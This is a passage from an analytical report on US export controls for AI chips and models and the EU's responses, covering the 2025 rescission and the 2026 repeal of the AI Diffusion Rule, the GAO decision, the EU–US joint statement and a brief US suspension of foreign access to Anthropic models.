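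Poland was blunter, with Standerski calling its place in the second category unacceptable and Polish officials telling the US embassy that the country was undoubtedly among America's closest allies. A deputy foreign minister expressed regret to the American ambassador on 15 January and was promised further technical and political consultations. In February Standerski told a parliamentary committee that the decision could harm economic relations with the United States and affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). Poland mostly appealed to the alliance in its own talks with Washington, but put more weight on the single market when acting as Council presidency.

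DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association representing more than 45,000 businesses, combined the two arguments. In its first reaction, on 14 January, it objected to the unequal treatment of both EU member states and NATO allies (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025). In its comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 9 May, it asked the United States to treat the EU as a single entity and put every member state in Tier 1 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025). It proposed closer cooperation on critical and dual-use technologies, but offered no specific safeguards against re-export. Four days later, BIS (2025) announced the rescission and accepted the diplomatic part of the complaint. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

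Some Europeans welcomed the restrictions. Philippe Notton, founder and chief executive of SiPearl, which designs processors for European supercomputers, told Science|Business that they were "very good news" for the European industry. He hoped they would persuade policymakers to invest before dependence on American technology grew. His company stood to benefit from such investment. He acknowledged that a European competitor to Nvidia's chips would need far more money, and that researchers would first have to stop relying on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which ties their work to its products.

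Modern Diplomacy's *Closed Door or New Opportunity* (2025) also saw a chance for Europe to develop its own technology. But it asked whether the €200 billion for AI that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in February would end up benefiting American companies like Nvidia. The doubt was reasonable because Europe's planned supercomputers needed chips that Europe could not yet make.

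Hoos pointed out that Europe could already exert pressure through the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that American chipmakers depend on to print circuits onto silicon. He did not recommend restricting access to the machines, because the attempt "may severely damage or destroy one of our European champions".

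## The rescission of May 2025 and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The seventeen capped member states therefore never faced an enforced limit. But BIS did not remove the rule from its regulations until 19 November 2026, so the division of EU member states remained in US law for another eighteen months.

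The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in a short press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed relations with other countries. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS promised to formalise the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement later.

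The bureau also issued three guidance documents that day. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing diversion, and guidance on advanced chips from China. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the third stated that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. BIS had put out an updated press release by 16 May, and the text on its website warns only of the "risks" of using such chips. Even the milder wording would have made data-centre operators in both tiers of EU member states hesitate to buy from Huawei, the most obvious alternative to American suppliers.

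The Commission welcomed the decision. Its spokesman, Regnier, said EU countries should be able to buy advanced American AI chips without limitations, according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. He also repeated, almost word for word, the Commission's January argument that the EU was not a security risk.

AP also attributes to Regnier the argument that the rule would have damaged American diplomacy by downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Those words come from the BIS press release of the same day, with only the tense changed. Regnier may have been quoting the Americans with approval, or AP may have named the wrong speaker. Either way, the judgement is American and should not count as the Commission's own.

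### Why Washington dropped the rule

Some evidence suggests that foreign objections mattered. AP wrote that the Commerce Department was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes protests from industry and US partners and allies. But neither account singles out the EU, and the BIS release does not mention it. More than a hundred countries had reason to complain, including the Gulf states that Trump was visiting that week.

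There is stronger evidence that American companies and the new administration influenced the rescission. Nvidia had opposed the rule since the day it was announced. The week before the rescission, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) described the rule as a top target for the administration and a number of AI and chip companies.

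Axios published that report on 7 May, two days before DIGITALEUROPE filed its comments and eight days before the comment period closed. Formal European submissions therefore can't have had much influence on the decision. Virkkunen and several governments had protested since January and may have had some influence earlier, but in February the Commission's negotiator told MEPs that talks on chips were on hold.

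European objections probably helped form a diplomatic complaint that the new administration readily adopted because it already wanted to drop its predecessor's rule. There is no sign that the objections decided the matter. Less than a year later, the same department drafted a rule that would have required permission for chip sales to every ally, which suggests that allied discontent alone was not a strong constraint.

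### The joint statement of August 2025

AI chips next appeared in the trade agreement that ended the summer's tariff negotiations. In a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavor" to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

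The statement treats the EU as a single customer, as the Commission had wanted, but it does not guarantee equal treatment of the twenty-seven member states or include any promise about how Washington will license sales to each of them. Data centres in the ten formerly unrestricted countries could buy all $40 billion worth of chips, and the EU would still have fulfilled its stated intention. The American undertaking is also conditional, and it is weak because the United States promises only to endeavour.

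The Commission also cannot make the purchase by itself. It can influence orders for public supercomputers, but private companies decide what to install in most data centres. The figure is therefore best read as a forecast with political backing.

The security undertaking may prove more important. The EU had said little about enforcement when it made its case in early 2025, and alignment with American requirements would fill that gap. But twenty-seven national licensing authorities would have to carry out the Commission's plan. If Washington later judged one of them too lax, it could argue that the country had not met the condition for easier exports and treat it differently from other members, even though the agreement was meant to secure chips for the whole Union.

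### Still law, but not enforced

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, about the legal status of the rescission. The GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May 2026. The decision notes that BIS had issued the press release in two versions. The web page stated that the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF stated that it had "initiated" one.

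The Commerce Department told the GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The GAO was not aware that the department had taken any of the steps needed for repeal, and concluded that the rule was still legally in effect.

The GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn new regulations. Commerce should therefore have submitted the policy to Congress and the head of the GAO before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO replied that a blanket refusal to enforce the rule removed licensing and reporting duties from every company it covered.

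Congress could in theory have used the act to strike down the non-enforcement policy, which would have ended the suspension of the caps, but this was unlikely. The more realistic risk for a Czech or Greek buyer was that BIS, which had suspended the cap with a press release, could restore it just as easily.

BIS also came close to imposing a different system, a draft of which appeared on the website of the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026. It would have required companies to seek permission for virtually all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments, according to a Reuters report carried in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. For 200,000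 or more, foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

The US government withdrew the draft on 13 March. An administration official said any discussions of it had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

As reported, the draft would have ended the division between German and Polish buyers by requiring both to seek permission. This would have addressed the Commission's argument about the single market, but not its claim that the EU was a trusted partner. The assurances between governments might also have required twenty-seven separate negotiations.

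The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified in May that the older licence requirement for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country had applied throughout. The requirement treated a Chinese group's subsidiary in Munich the same as one in Warsaw.

### The Anthropic models in June 2026

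The next dispute over access concerned AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security and was concerned that the models could be used in cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would "abruptly disable" them for all users, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, describes an Americans-only order that locked Europeans out. In both accounts, European customers lost access to the models within days.

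Regnier responded for the Commission that Sunday. He accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but called these a shared challenge and said that contingency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission was examining the practical consequences for European users.

He objected to a different kind of discrimination. The 2025 rule had divided the EU, whereas the June order separated Americans from everyone else and left Germans and Austrians in the same position. The order created no new border inside the single market, so the Commission could not use its strongest argument from the year before. It could argue only that the EU was a reliable partner, which Japan or the United Kingdom could have argued equally well.

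The June order was also harsher than the AI Diffusion Rule in that it stopped foreign customers from using the models over the internet, which the rule had allowed. A cap on chips would have left existing computers running, but a company that had built its work around one of these models could suddenly lose access to it.

The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). White writes in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that it did so after Anthropic had worked to address the government's concerns. Little in White's account suggests that the Commission's objection played a role.

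MEPs took up the matter on 14 July, this time questioning the supplier, when the internal market committee (IMCO) held a hearing with Anthropic. The company had no treaty duty to answer them. The committee had requested its head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak told Politico that the hearing showed Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

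Van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to protect people and businesses in Europe as well as in the United States, and to ensure that nobody used the model as a weapon "for geopolitical gain". Dirk Gotink, also from the Netherlands, said the American decision showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had expected. Greenberg replied that Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a sustainable framework that gave customers and governments more predictability. A company cannot promise foreign customers access that its own government may forbid, so he could hardly have offered more.

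The Commission saw the episode as another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Parliament had adopted a resolution on that subject in January 2026, and the chip and cloud proposals of the same year are part of the same effort. They relate to the chip dispute only indirectly. A stronger European industry would reduce the damage from a future American cap, but the EU's intention to buy $40 billion of American chips suggests it will remain dependent on them for some years.

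### The repeal of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in a regulation mainly about remote access to chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. Gayed (2026) notes in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the regulation deletes Supplement No. 5, the list that had separated the ten member states from the other seventeen. The regulation also removes the country caps, the quotas for validated end users and the controls on model weights.

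According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the 2025 rule's worldwide coverage of advanced chips made abroad with US technology. A buyer in Prague no longer needs a licence merely because of its location, but US re-export law still applies to the chips.

The new regulation requires licences for exports to five more countries that BIS considers at high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None is in the EU. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt there if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A French cloud company that wants to equip a data centre in Singapore therefore needs a licence, but an American competitor does not. The same is true of a Polish company, now that universal validated status no longer exists.

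Data centres within the EU face a further condition. Their suppliers need a licence if they know that a centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which in H100 chips comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is the same in Paris and Warsaw. A centre that already provided more than the threshold amount when the regulation came out has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

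Cyprus may be a special case because several of the new controls refer to a list of arms-embargoed countries. The United States began restricting arms sales to the island in 1987 and has more recently waived the restrictions for limited periods, so a Cypriot company would have to check the current list before assuming it had the same rights as a German one.

The new regulation does not otherwise distinguish between EU member states, but it lets the United States single one out. The commerce secretary can add any country to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion, or restrict imports from them. The EU's common trade policy would not prevent the United States from designating a single member state. BIS is accepting comments on the regulation until 19 January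 2027.
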